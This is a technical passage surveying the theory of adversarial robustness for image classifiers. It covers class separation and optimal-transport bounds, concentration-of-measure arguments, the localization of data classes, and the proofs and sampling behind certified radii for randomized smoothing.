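where C is the lowest average cost of matching the two classes. In the example, 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs cost 1, so C is 0.9 and the error is 5%. If every image has a partner within 2ε, C is zero and no classifier can beat a coin toss. If D is greater than 2ε, C is 1 and the lowest error is zero. A single conflicting duplicate barely changes C, although it reduces D to zero.

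Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The classes were so well separated under the l-infinity distance that Bhagoji and colleagues considered the bounds uninteresting and moved them to an appendix. According to Yang and colleagues, both optimal-transport papers found a lower bound of zero for attacks of typical size.

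Under the l2 distance, trained networks did worse than the bound. Adversarial training completely failed at attack sizes above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet forcing every classifier down to chance would take a much larger attack on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. By this measure the CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart, but training fails there at a smaller attack size. The smallest l2 distance Park and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 training images is 2.830, so unavoidable errors cannot begin until the attack size reaches half that distance, about 1.4. Training therefore failed at roughly the attack size where such errors first become possible, well below the size where they could be common.

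With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to move three or more images from different classes to the same point, where the classifier can be right about only one of them. The number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found that ignoring combinations of many classes does no harm and makes the computation practical on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

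### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Yang and colleagues concluded from the gaps and their existence theorem that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They were replying in particular to Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a distribution on which no highly accurate classifier is robust. There, one coordinate gives the label with occasional errors, and each of the others follows a bell curve centred on r for one class and −r for the other. Yang and colleagues point out that such classes always overlap, and that the proof applies only to attacks of size 2r or more. In real datasets, the gaps between classes are much larger than the usual attacks.

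They also checked that neural networks can represent the classifier they had proved to exist. Networks trained with access to the test images correctly classified 99.98% of those images in MNIST, 99.90% in SVHN and 99.99% in CIFAR-10 under attack. This shows that the networks have enough capacity, but not whether they could do as well on images they had not seen.

Park and colleagues reject Yang and colleagues' conclusion and argue that the conflict is inherent in pixel space. They call a dataset aligned if any two images in the same class are closer together than any two images from different classes. In an aligned dataset, the nearest neighbour always has the right label. None of the datasets they measured is aligned, and nearest-neighbour accuracy is mostly poor, which they take as evidence for their view.

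The argument has two weaknesses. First, alignment is sufficient for agreement but far from necessary. Two MNIST images of the same digit can be more than 15 apart in l2 distance, over five times the smallest gap between digits, yet the nearest neighbour still gives the right label 96.92% of the time. Second, and more importantly, a poor result for one classification rule does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the conflict would have to hold for every classifier. Yang and colleagues claimed only that an accurate and robust classifier exists. People provide some independent support for this claim because, as Prach and Lampert note, they are usually accurate on such images and unaffected by tiny changes.

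Still, Park and colleagues are right that separation is not enough, and the random-label control is stronger evidence for this than their own figures. With random labels, the smallest gap between training images is 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, both more than 2ε, and the optimal-transport bound on those images would also be zero. Yet nobody can predict random labels on new images, so a sample can have a gap wider than 2ε even when its labels cannot be learned at all.

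Every finite dataset has some gap between its classes unless two identical images have different labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) defines a dataset's separation constant as half the smallest l2 distance between differently labelled examples. The paper is about how large a network must be to fit such a dataset robustly, so only the finite dataset matters there. Claims about new images depend on what the sample shows about the distribution behind it.

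None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image. If 0.03% of all such photographs were that close, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably below 0.03%, provided that new photographs come from the same source and are selected in the same way. This does not establish a gap between whole classes, because it covers only distances to the 50,000 training images. Cats and dogs outside the dataset may be much closer to each other, and adding images can narrow the smallest gap but not widen it.

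### How much data a robust classifier needs

Prach and Lampert take a position between the two sides. They accept that a robust and accurate classifier exists for ordinary images, but argue that learning one may take far more data than learning an accurate one. They proved that this can happen with an artificial example:

1. Each input has d coordinates. All except the last are +1 or −1 at random.
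2. A rule drawn at random from all possible rules determines the label from these large coordinates.
3. The last coordinate is a tiny number, positive for one label and negative for the other.

A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a tiny change. Someone who knew the rule that gives each combination of +1 and −1 its label could ignore the last coordinate and withstand any change smaller than 1. The training data show the labels only for the combinations they contain, and 23 coordinates are enough that 50,000 examples contain very few of them. Any learning method has to guess the rest, so its accuracy under attack is below 51% on average. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so this is another case where the classes are far apart but neighbouring inputs don't tend to share a label.

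Prach and Lampert also proved that if some classifier withstands l-infinity changes of size δ, the nearest-neighbour rule will reach 99% accuracy under changes of half that size, given 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3072 and δ set to half the measured gap, this is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. The formula allows for images anywhere in the cube of possible pixel values, but real photographs occupy very little of it.

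A rough estimate that assumes the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface is less extreme but still discouraging. For the gap in CIFAR-10 to guarantee agreement, the typical distance to the nearest training image would have to fall from about 0.48 to 0.21. That would take roughly 3,000 times as many images if they lay on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, and about ten million times as many if the surface had twenty dimensions. D would probably shrink as images were added.

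Neural networks need not rely on pixel distances in this way, and they improve faster with more data. Prach and Lampert trained networks with built-in limits on how fast their scores can change as the input changes, which provide certificates without added noise. They varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training subset while keeping total computation fixed. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.14. The pattern was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-100, with slower gains near chance level and near 100%.

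One of their networks reached 61.7% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The radius of 0.14 is a tenth of what the smallest l2 gap would allow, so the closeness of the classes does not explain the remaining errors. At five points per doubling of the dataset, reaching 90% would take about six doublings, or more than three million images. The true number is probably higher, because the gains shrink as accuracy rises.

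## Whether high dimension forces the classes close together

The measured gaps are between sampled images, and the complete classes could be much closer together. Concentration of measure gives a reason to expect this. It is the theorem that, for widely spread distributions in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If one class is such a set, almost every member of the other classes lies close to it.

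### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Let E be any set of points, P(E) its probability, and E_ε the set of all points within l2 distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relates this to the older fact that, among shapes of equal area in the plane, a disc grows least when a thin border is added. Among sets of equal probability under a Gaussian distribution, the ones that grow least are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut.

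Suppose a boundary of any shape splits data with 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, into two equally likely classes, A and B. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ(0.674) = 0.75, the points in B or within 0.674 of it have a total probability of at least 75%. B accounts for 50%, so at least 25% comes from A, which means that at least half of A lies within 0.674 of B. The same holds with A and B swapped. At least 95% of each class lies within a distance of 2 of the other.

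The dimension determines how far apart typical points are, although it does not appear in the inequality. Two random points are about √(2 × 3,072), or 78, apart. Half of the points in each class are therefore less than a hundredth of that distance from the other class.

If the boundary is flat, a point's distance from it depends on a single coordinate, so half the points lie within 0.674 of it, however many other coordinates there are. Curving the boundary brings it closer to the points. Nearly all the points lie about 55 from the centre, give or take 0.7, so if the boundary is a sphere that encloses half of them, half of all the points lie within about 0.48 of it.

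The nearby points of the other class are possible inputs, but they practically never turn up in a sample. Among 50,000 random points from this distribution, the closest pair would be about 72 apart, however the points were labelled.

### Nearby errors on concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) published the first well-known application to adversarial examples in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited under its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres". They assumed that the data are spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. The classes are 0.3 apart, so there is a perfect classifier that can withstand any change smaller than 0.15.

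Their theorem is about classifiers that make some errors. If a classifier correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the bound is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The bound holds however the errors are arranged, because even the most compact arrangement, a cap around one pole, must extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the sphere.

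Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million new ones. An attack that kept to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two points in a random sample of 10,000 from the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, became perfect with unlimited training data. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 axes of its ellipsoid had the wrong length, which an attacker could exploit. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should give a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. It links points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. Points on the inner sphere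 then form one large cluster, while those on the outer sphere, which are typically 1.84 apart, stay isolated.

In this dataset, then, class locality holds for the true labels, and only the classifier's mistakes are close by. The theorem does not carry over to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues made a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most, which gave them a set containing about 1% of MNIST digits. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. A low error rate does not force errors to be that close on MNIST, because the digits vary far more in some directions than in others.

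### Classes spread through the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to perfect classifiers. They assumed that each class has a bounded density in the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest density a class reaches anywhere, where U = 1 would mean that the class fills the cube evenly. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the cube. With probability at least

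1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets a random member of that class wrong or gives a different label to some point within l2 distance ε of it. The exponent here includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who found a misprint in the original statement.

The proof has three steps:

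1. The classifier gives other labels to at least half of the cube.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of its volume is farther than ε from that half.
3. The class has at most U times that much probability there.

The inequality for the cube follows from the Gaussian one. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian point gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. So if two classes of equal size together filled the cube uniformly, at least half of each would lie within 0.27 of the other, whereas two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 23 apart. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites similar results for uniformly filled spheres and balls.

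The conclusion is much weaker for l-infinity attacks. Suppose the label depends only on whether one pixel's value is above 0.5. Half of each class is within 0.25 of the boundary, which is close to the limit, but an attack that changes each coordinate by at most 8/255 can move only about 6% of each class across it. Shafahi and colleagues note that, because of such examples, their l-infinity bound can't be made much stronger.

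Whether the theorem guarantees anything depends on U. Suppose a class uses only a range of length 0.9 in each of the 3,072 coordinates. Even this mild restriction confines the class to less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the cube, so U is more than 10¹⁴⁰. At ε = 10, the factor that multiplies U is about 10⁻¹³⁸. The guaranteed probability is then below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

U is infinite if the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. But if the surface has a few dozen dimensions and the noise changes each pixel by at most 0.05 in either direction, U could still be around 10³⁰⁰⁰.

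Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the dimension. They considered enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies all l2 distances by b, and they proved that it also multiplies the attack size needed to defeat every classifier by b. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although the dimensions are nearly equal. They attributed this partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, and they called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on distributions that nobody knows exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also expresses doubt that high-dimensional geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

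### Localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) replied in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that natural images probably violate the assumption of evenly spread data. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, and certified classifiers exist, so something about the data must make robustness possible.

The property they identified is localization, which means that almost all of the data's probability sits in a very small part of the volume of input space. More exactly, a class in n dimensions is localized, with parameters C, ε and δ, if some set of volume at most C × e^(−nε) contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", a term that is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

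They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. They scaled the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assumed that no data lie within ε of its edge. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ when an attacker may change each input by up to ε in l2 distance, then at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ. If the K classes are equally common, all of them are localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

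1. The error rate under attack is an average over the classes, so it is at most δ for at least one class. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label.
2. A member of the class is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. Call the set of such points the core of A. It contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε around each point of the core gives a set that still lies within A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower limit on the volume of such a sum, the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A's volume. This is less than e^(−nε).

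The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so withstanding l2 changes of 1.4 corresponds to an ε of about 0.05. The core then has at most 10⁻⁶⁸ of A's volume. Shrinking a ball's radius by 5% in 3,072 dimensions reduces its volume by the same factor, so such a small fraction is less remarkable than it looks.

Localization doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes may be localized in the same place. For example, a Gaussian cloud in the middle of the cube with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate has nearly all its probability in about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume. If any boundary splits the cloud into two equally probable classes, both are extremely localized, but half of each class lies within 0.034 of the other.

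Smooth image generators can have the same problem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi that every classifier has adversarial examples when a generator turns Gaussian random numbers smoothly into pictures. If a step of length 1 in the random numbers changes the picture by at most L, half of each of two equal classes lies within 0.674 × L of the other class, even if the pictures form a very thin surface. This distance is less striking when there are few random numbers, because typical draws are then closer together. Two typical draws of ten numbers are about 4.4 apart, compared with 78 for draws of 3,072.

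Pal and colleagues therefore defined a stronger condition, strong localization. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If this holds, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of size ε. It gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except points that are also within ε of another class's set.

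This definition does not limit the volume of the sets. It essentially requires separation by 2ε, with a few exceptions, so it extends the existence theorem of Yang and colleagues to classes that overlap slightly. Neither theorem gives a practical way to find the classifier.

### Classes near subspaces

Pal and colleagues illustrated strong localization with two thin slabs in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over the points whose first coordinate is within w/2 of zero, for a tiny w. Class 2 is defined the same way using the second coordinate. Each slab surrounds a flat subspace, and the two slabs cross where the first two coordinates are both near zero.

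The classifier assigns label 1 if the first coordinate is within w/2 + ε of zero and the second is not, and label 2 if the second is within that distance and the first is not. An attack of size ε can succeed against a member of class 1 only if its second coordinate is within w/2 + 2ε of zero. That coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 1, so a fraction w/2 + 2ε of the class meets this condition. For w = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, about 10% of each class is at risk, regardless of the number of dimensions.

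That result is unimpressive, because evenly spread data in the same cube, cut in half at zero in one coordinate, would have only 5% at risk. The slabs cross too often because they are thin in only one direction.

Subspaces with few dimensions separate the classes much better. Suppose class 1 varies only in the first ten coordinates and class 2 only in the next ten, with every other coordinate at zero. A classifier can compare the lengths of the two ten-coordinate parts and pick the class whose part is longer. An attack of size 0.5 can succeed only against points less than 0.71 from the centre. Fewer than one point in 10,000 is that close, because all ten coordinates would have to be small at once. This share doesn't depend on the total number of dimensions.

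Pal and colleagues built a practical classifier on the same idea. It reconstructs a new image from a few training images and returns the most common label among them. They proved that the classifier chooses the same training images throughout a polyhedron, which can extend far in some directions. On MNIST, the classifier remained accurate under attacks that stayed within its certified regions, including some too large for randomized smoothing to withstand. These attacks favor their method, so the comparison does not show that it has larger l2 radii.

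### Testing localization in natural images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localized. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the label is the generator. For each class, they found the principal components and measured the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contained every image. Their score is

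λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

so the sides of the box have a typical length of e^(−λ). A positive score that does not fall towards zero as n grows is the exponentially small volume that the definition requires.

The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has 300 original images per class and Food-30 has 500, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them.

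| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 0.43 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

Every class had a clearly positive score, and the scores rose with resolution. For VegSeed, the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 to about 0.05. At these scores, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies almost nothing about such images. Even at the lowest average score, 0.80, it guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker may change pixel values by about 0.5 on average, half the full range.

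The evidence is weaker than it appears. A few hundred original images can vary in only a few hundred directions, so the width of the box in the thousands of other directions depends on how the copies were altered. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that the copies are a numerical device and do not faithfully represent the class. Having barely more images than dimensions also makes the thinnest directions look thinner than they are. For Gaussian data, this would add roughly 0.4 to the score at 96 × 96 and almost nothing at 32 × 32. That is too little to explain the rise, but neighbouring pixels also become more alike at higher resolution, which lowers the volume without separating the classes.

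The classes share most of their localization. At 96 × 96, a typical side of a Food-30 class's box is about two thirds as long as that of the whole dataset's box. Photographs of food occupy a tiny part of input space, and photographs of pizza occupy a somewhat smaller part of that. The featureless Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.05 would score about 0.9 on this test at 32 × 32, slightly more than the average VegSeed or Food-30 class, yet if it were divided into two classes, no classifier could be robust on them. The test therefore undermines the inevitability theorem's assumption but does not show that the classes are far apart.

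### Why attacks get easier at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also trained 192 networks, some with defences, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

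The l2 distance rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30, because there are 39 times as many coordinates. If the extra pixels had been copies, as in the enlarged MNIST digits, the best possible classifier's tolerance would have risen about sixfold.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry, the data or the networks are responsible. The networks seem the most likely cause. A classifier for large images can always shrink them to 64 × 64 and apply the small-image network. Averaging neighbouring pixels cannot increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would tolerate roughly as much change per pixel as the small-image network does. It would also have that network's accuracy on unaltered images, which is usually lower. So higher resolution need not make robust classification harder, even if it makes networks trained in the usual way easier to attack.

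### What would settle the question

Settling the question for real images would require knowing what share of each complete class lies within a given distance of the others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider strong localization generally intractable to test. Pal and colleagues believe that natural images have this property, reasoning that a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on human judgement rather than measurement.

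Certified accuracy on new images can show that classes are not close together, though it can't show that they are, because a certificate rules out any other answer nearby. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common and together filled the cube evenly, the inequality for the cube would limit any classifier's certified accuracy to about 3% at an l2 radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues measured 49%. Real photographs are therefore not spread out in the way that would force their classes this close together, at least for about half of the photographs and up to that radius. Higher certified accuracy at larger radii would extend this conclusion.

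A low certified accuracy would not prove that the classes are close together, since a better classifier might exist. To show that they are, one would have to find, for a large share of new photographs, a nearby image that people assign to a different class.

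## How agreement under noise becomes a robustness guarantee

The certified radius of a smoothed classifier depends only on the noise level and on how a picture's noisy copies divide among the labels.

Let f be the base classifier, x an input and ε a draw of Gaussian noise with level σ. The vote share of a label c at x is the probability that f(x + ε) = c, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest vote share. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and a label's vote share is the fraction of that cloud in the region where f returns that label.

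Suppose label A has a vote share of at least pA, and every other label has at most pB, which is no larger than pA. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A at every point whose l2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If only pA is known, the other labels have at most 1 − pA between them, so that value can stand in for pB. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

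R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

| Vote share of the top label | Φ⁻¹ of the share | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

The longer formula gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread across several labels. With a top share of 0.80 and no other label above 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.62 instead of 0.42. With a top share of 0.40 and a runner-up at 0.20, it is 0.15, whereas the short formula gives no radius because no label has a majority. Most implementations still use the short formula, according to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020). Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the radius only slightly, because the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

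### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The short formula is easier to prove because it only compares A with all other classes combined. When an attacker moves the picture from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the base classifier's regions stay fixed. A's region contained a share pA of the old cloud, and we need to know the smallest share of the new cloud it could contain. The region could have any shape, so we have to find the one that makes this share smallest.

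Moving the cloud makes points ahead of x more likely and points behind it less likely. At a point z, the new density divided by the old one is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)),

where |δ| is the length of the move. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The other directions cancel out, which is why the number of dimensions does not appear in the radius. The table divides input space into four strips and shows what happens when the cloud moves by exactly σ.

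| Position relative to x, along the move | Share of the old cloud | Share of the new cloud | New share ÷ old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than σ behind | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| Up to σ behind | 34.1% | 13.6% | 0.40 |
| Up to σ ahead | 34.1% | 34.1% | 1.00 |
| More than σ ahead | 15.9% | 50.0% | 3.15 |

Suppose A gets 84.1% of the votes at x. If A's region leaves out only the strip farthest behind x along the direction of the move, A gets 97.7% of the votes after the move. If the region instead leaves out only the strip farthest ahead, so that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, A gets only 50.0% and no longer has a majority.

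No other shape is worse. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best way to test which of two distributions a sample came from. Here the two distributions are the old and new clouds, and the lemma has a short proof:

1. Let H be everything behind a flat cut perpendicular to δ, placed so that H contains a share pA of the old cloud. Let S be any other region with the same share.
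2. The part of S outside H and the part of H outside S contain equal shares of the old cloud. Call this share q.
3. Let t be the density ratio at the cut. Beyond the cut the ratio is at least t, and behind it the ratio is at most t.
4. In the new cloud, the part of S outside H therefore has a share of at least t × q, and the part of H outside S has at most t × q.
5. The rest of S and H is the same, so S contains at least as much of the new cloud as H does.

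It remains to work out when A loses its majority in this worst case. The cut lies σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x, because that is where a flat boundary leaves a share pA behind it. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the cut by |δ|, so A's new share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ).

After the input moves by δ, A's guaranteed share of the votes is more than one half exactly when |δ| is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.80, this limit is 0.42. A move of 0.3 leaves A with at least 59% of the votes whatever the base classifier is, and a move of 0.42 could reduce A's share to half.

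To derive the longer formula, we apply the same argument to a rival label B. B's share rises most when its region lies entirely beyond a second flat cut farther ahead and the move carries the cloud towards it. The share can then rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). Setting this equal to A's lowest possible share and solving for |δ| gives R.

Nearly the same expression appears in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, where half-spaces grow the least of all sets with equal probability when each is expanded by the same distance. Half-spaces also gain the most probability when the noise cloud shifts towards them, so in smoothing the formula gives an upper limit on how many votes an attacker can gain.

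### A second proof from the slope of the vote share

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved the theorem by bounding how fast a label's vote share can change as the input moves. If p(x) is the label's vote share at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, for every base classifier.

1. When the input moves a short way in some direction, copies whose noise points that way gain weight and copies whose noise points the other way lose it. The slope of p is therefore the average of the noise component in that direction, divided by σ², with copies outside the label's region counted as zero.
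2. For a given value of p, this average is largest if the label's region contains the copies that lie farthest ahead. That region is again a half-space. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
3. The slope of the function Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ and leaves 1/σ.

So as the input moves, Φ⁻¹ of A's share falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and Φ⁻¹ of B's share rises by at most 1/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. Dividing the initial gap by 2/σ gives R.

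The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters most when the vote is lopsided. Since φ never exceeds 0.40, the raw vote share changes by at most 0.40/σ per unit of distance, and that limit alone gives a radius. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01 at σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.61, whereas using Φ⁻¹ gives 1.16. Even for a unanimous vote, the raw limit gives a radius of at most 1.25σ. It is too cautious because a vote share can change that fast only near 50%. At 99% the share can change only about one-fifteenth as fast, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this.

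This proof, like the guarantee for separated classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, combines slowly changing scores with a clear lead for one class. But in smoothing, the scores change slowly because they are averaged over noise, and the lead comes from the vote, so the classes need not be separated.

### How much the radius leaves out

Lecuyer and colleagues published the first guarantee for smoothing, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Li and colleagues improved the guarantee with tools from information theory. For shares of 0.99 and 0.01 at σ = 0.5, the first formula gives a radius of about 0.28, the second gives about 0.95, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.16.

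No radius larger than R can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any move longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier, the one with flat boundaries from the proof, that has the given shares at x but whose smoothed version does not return A after the move. The set of moves guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged is therefore exactly an l2 ball, and no larger set of any shape would be safe for every base classifier with those shares.

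For a base classifier with two labels and a single flat boundary, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. Smoothing changes none of this classifier's answers, because more than half of an input's noisy copies always fall on the same side of the boundary as the input. For example, the two-pixel picture with values 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.21 from the boundary between "dark" and "bright". At σ = 0.5, 66% of its noisy copies keep the label, and the theorem converts this share into a radius of 0.21.

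With curved or multiple boundaries, the true radius may be far larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues give an example on a line with σ = 1, where the base classifier returns one label between −t and t and another label everywhere else. If t is 0.613, the outer label wins 54% of the votes at 0, so the certified radius there is 0.1. But no interval of that width can contain more than 46% of the cloud, wherever the cloud is centred, so the outer label wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete, which means that a small certified radius does not prove that a harmful change exists.

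Knowing more about the base classifier could therefore justify a larger radius, but that would require analysing the network's decision boundary, which the vote makes unnecessary.

### Estimating the vote share by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound for pA in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
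3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound from this count. With a failure rate of 0.001, this is the vote share at which a count at least this high would occur with probability 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies are needed because a label may lead in the first sample partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. If step 1 picks the wrong label, that label's true share is at most one half, so step 4 nearly always ends in abstention. A certificate can be false only if the bound exceeds the label's true share, which happens with probability at most one in a thousand.

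With 100,000 noisy copies, allowing for an unlucky sample shrinks the radius only slightly. If the classifier assigns the label to 80,000 of them, the lower bound on the label's share is 0.796 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.414, compared with 0.421 for a share known to be exactly 0.80. If it assigned the label to 80 out of only 100 copies, the bound would be about 0.65 and the radius about 0.2.

Using a lower bound on the vote share reduces the radius more when the vote is unanimous. Even if all n copies vote for the same label, the true share might be slightly less than 1, and the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). This caps the radius, as the table shows.

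| Noisy copies, all unanimous | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

At the lower end of the table, using ten times as many copies raises the cap by only about 0.5σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, roughly twice Cohen and colleagues' estimate. A stricter failure rate lowers the cap only a little. With 100,000 copies and a failure rate of one in a million, the cap would still be about 3.6σ.

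The measurements show the cap's effect. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, where the cap is 0.95, it was 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. A summary table in the paper lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 on ImageNet under σ = 0.5, but that radius is beyond the cap, and the detailed results list the figure under σ = 1.0.

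Abstention is common when the noise is heavy. Salman and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 8.0% of test images when chosen for a radius of 0.25, and on 29.5% when chosen for a radius of 1.0. Training the base classifier differently reduced these rates to 1.7% and 5.8%, without changing the theorem or the sampling procedure.

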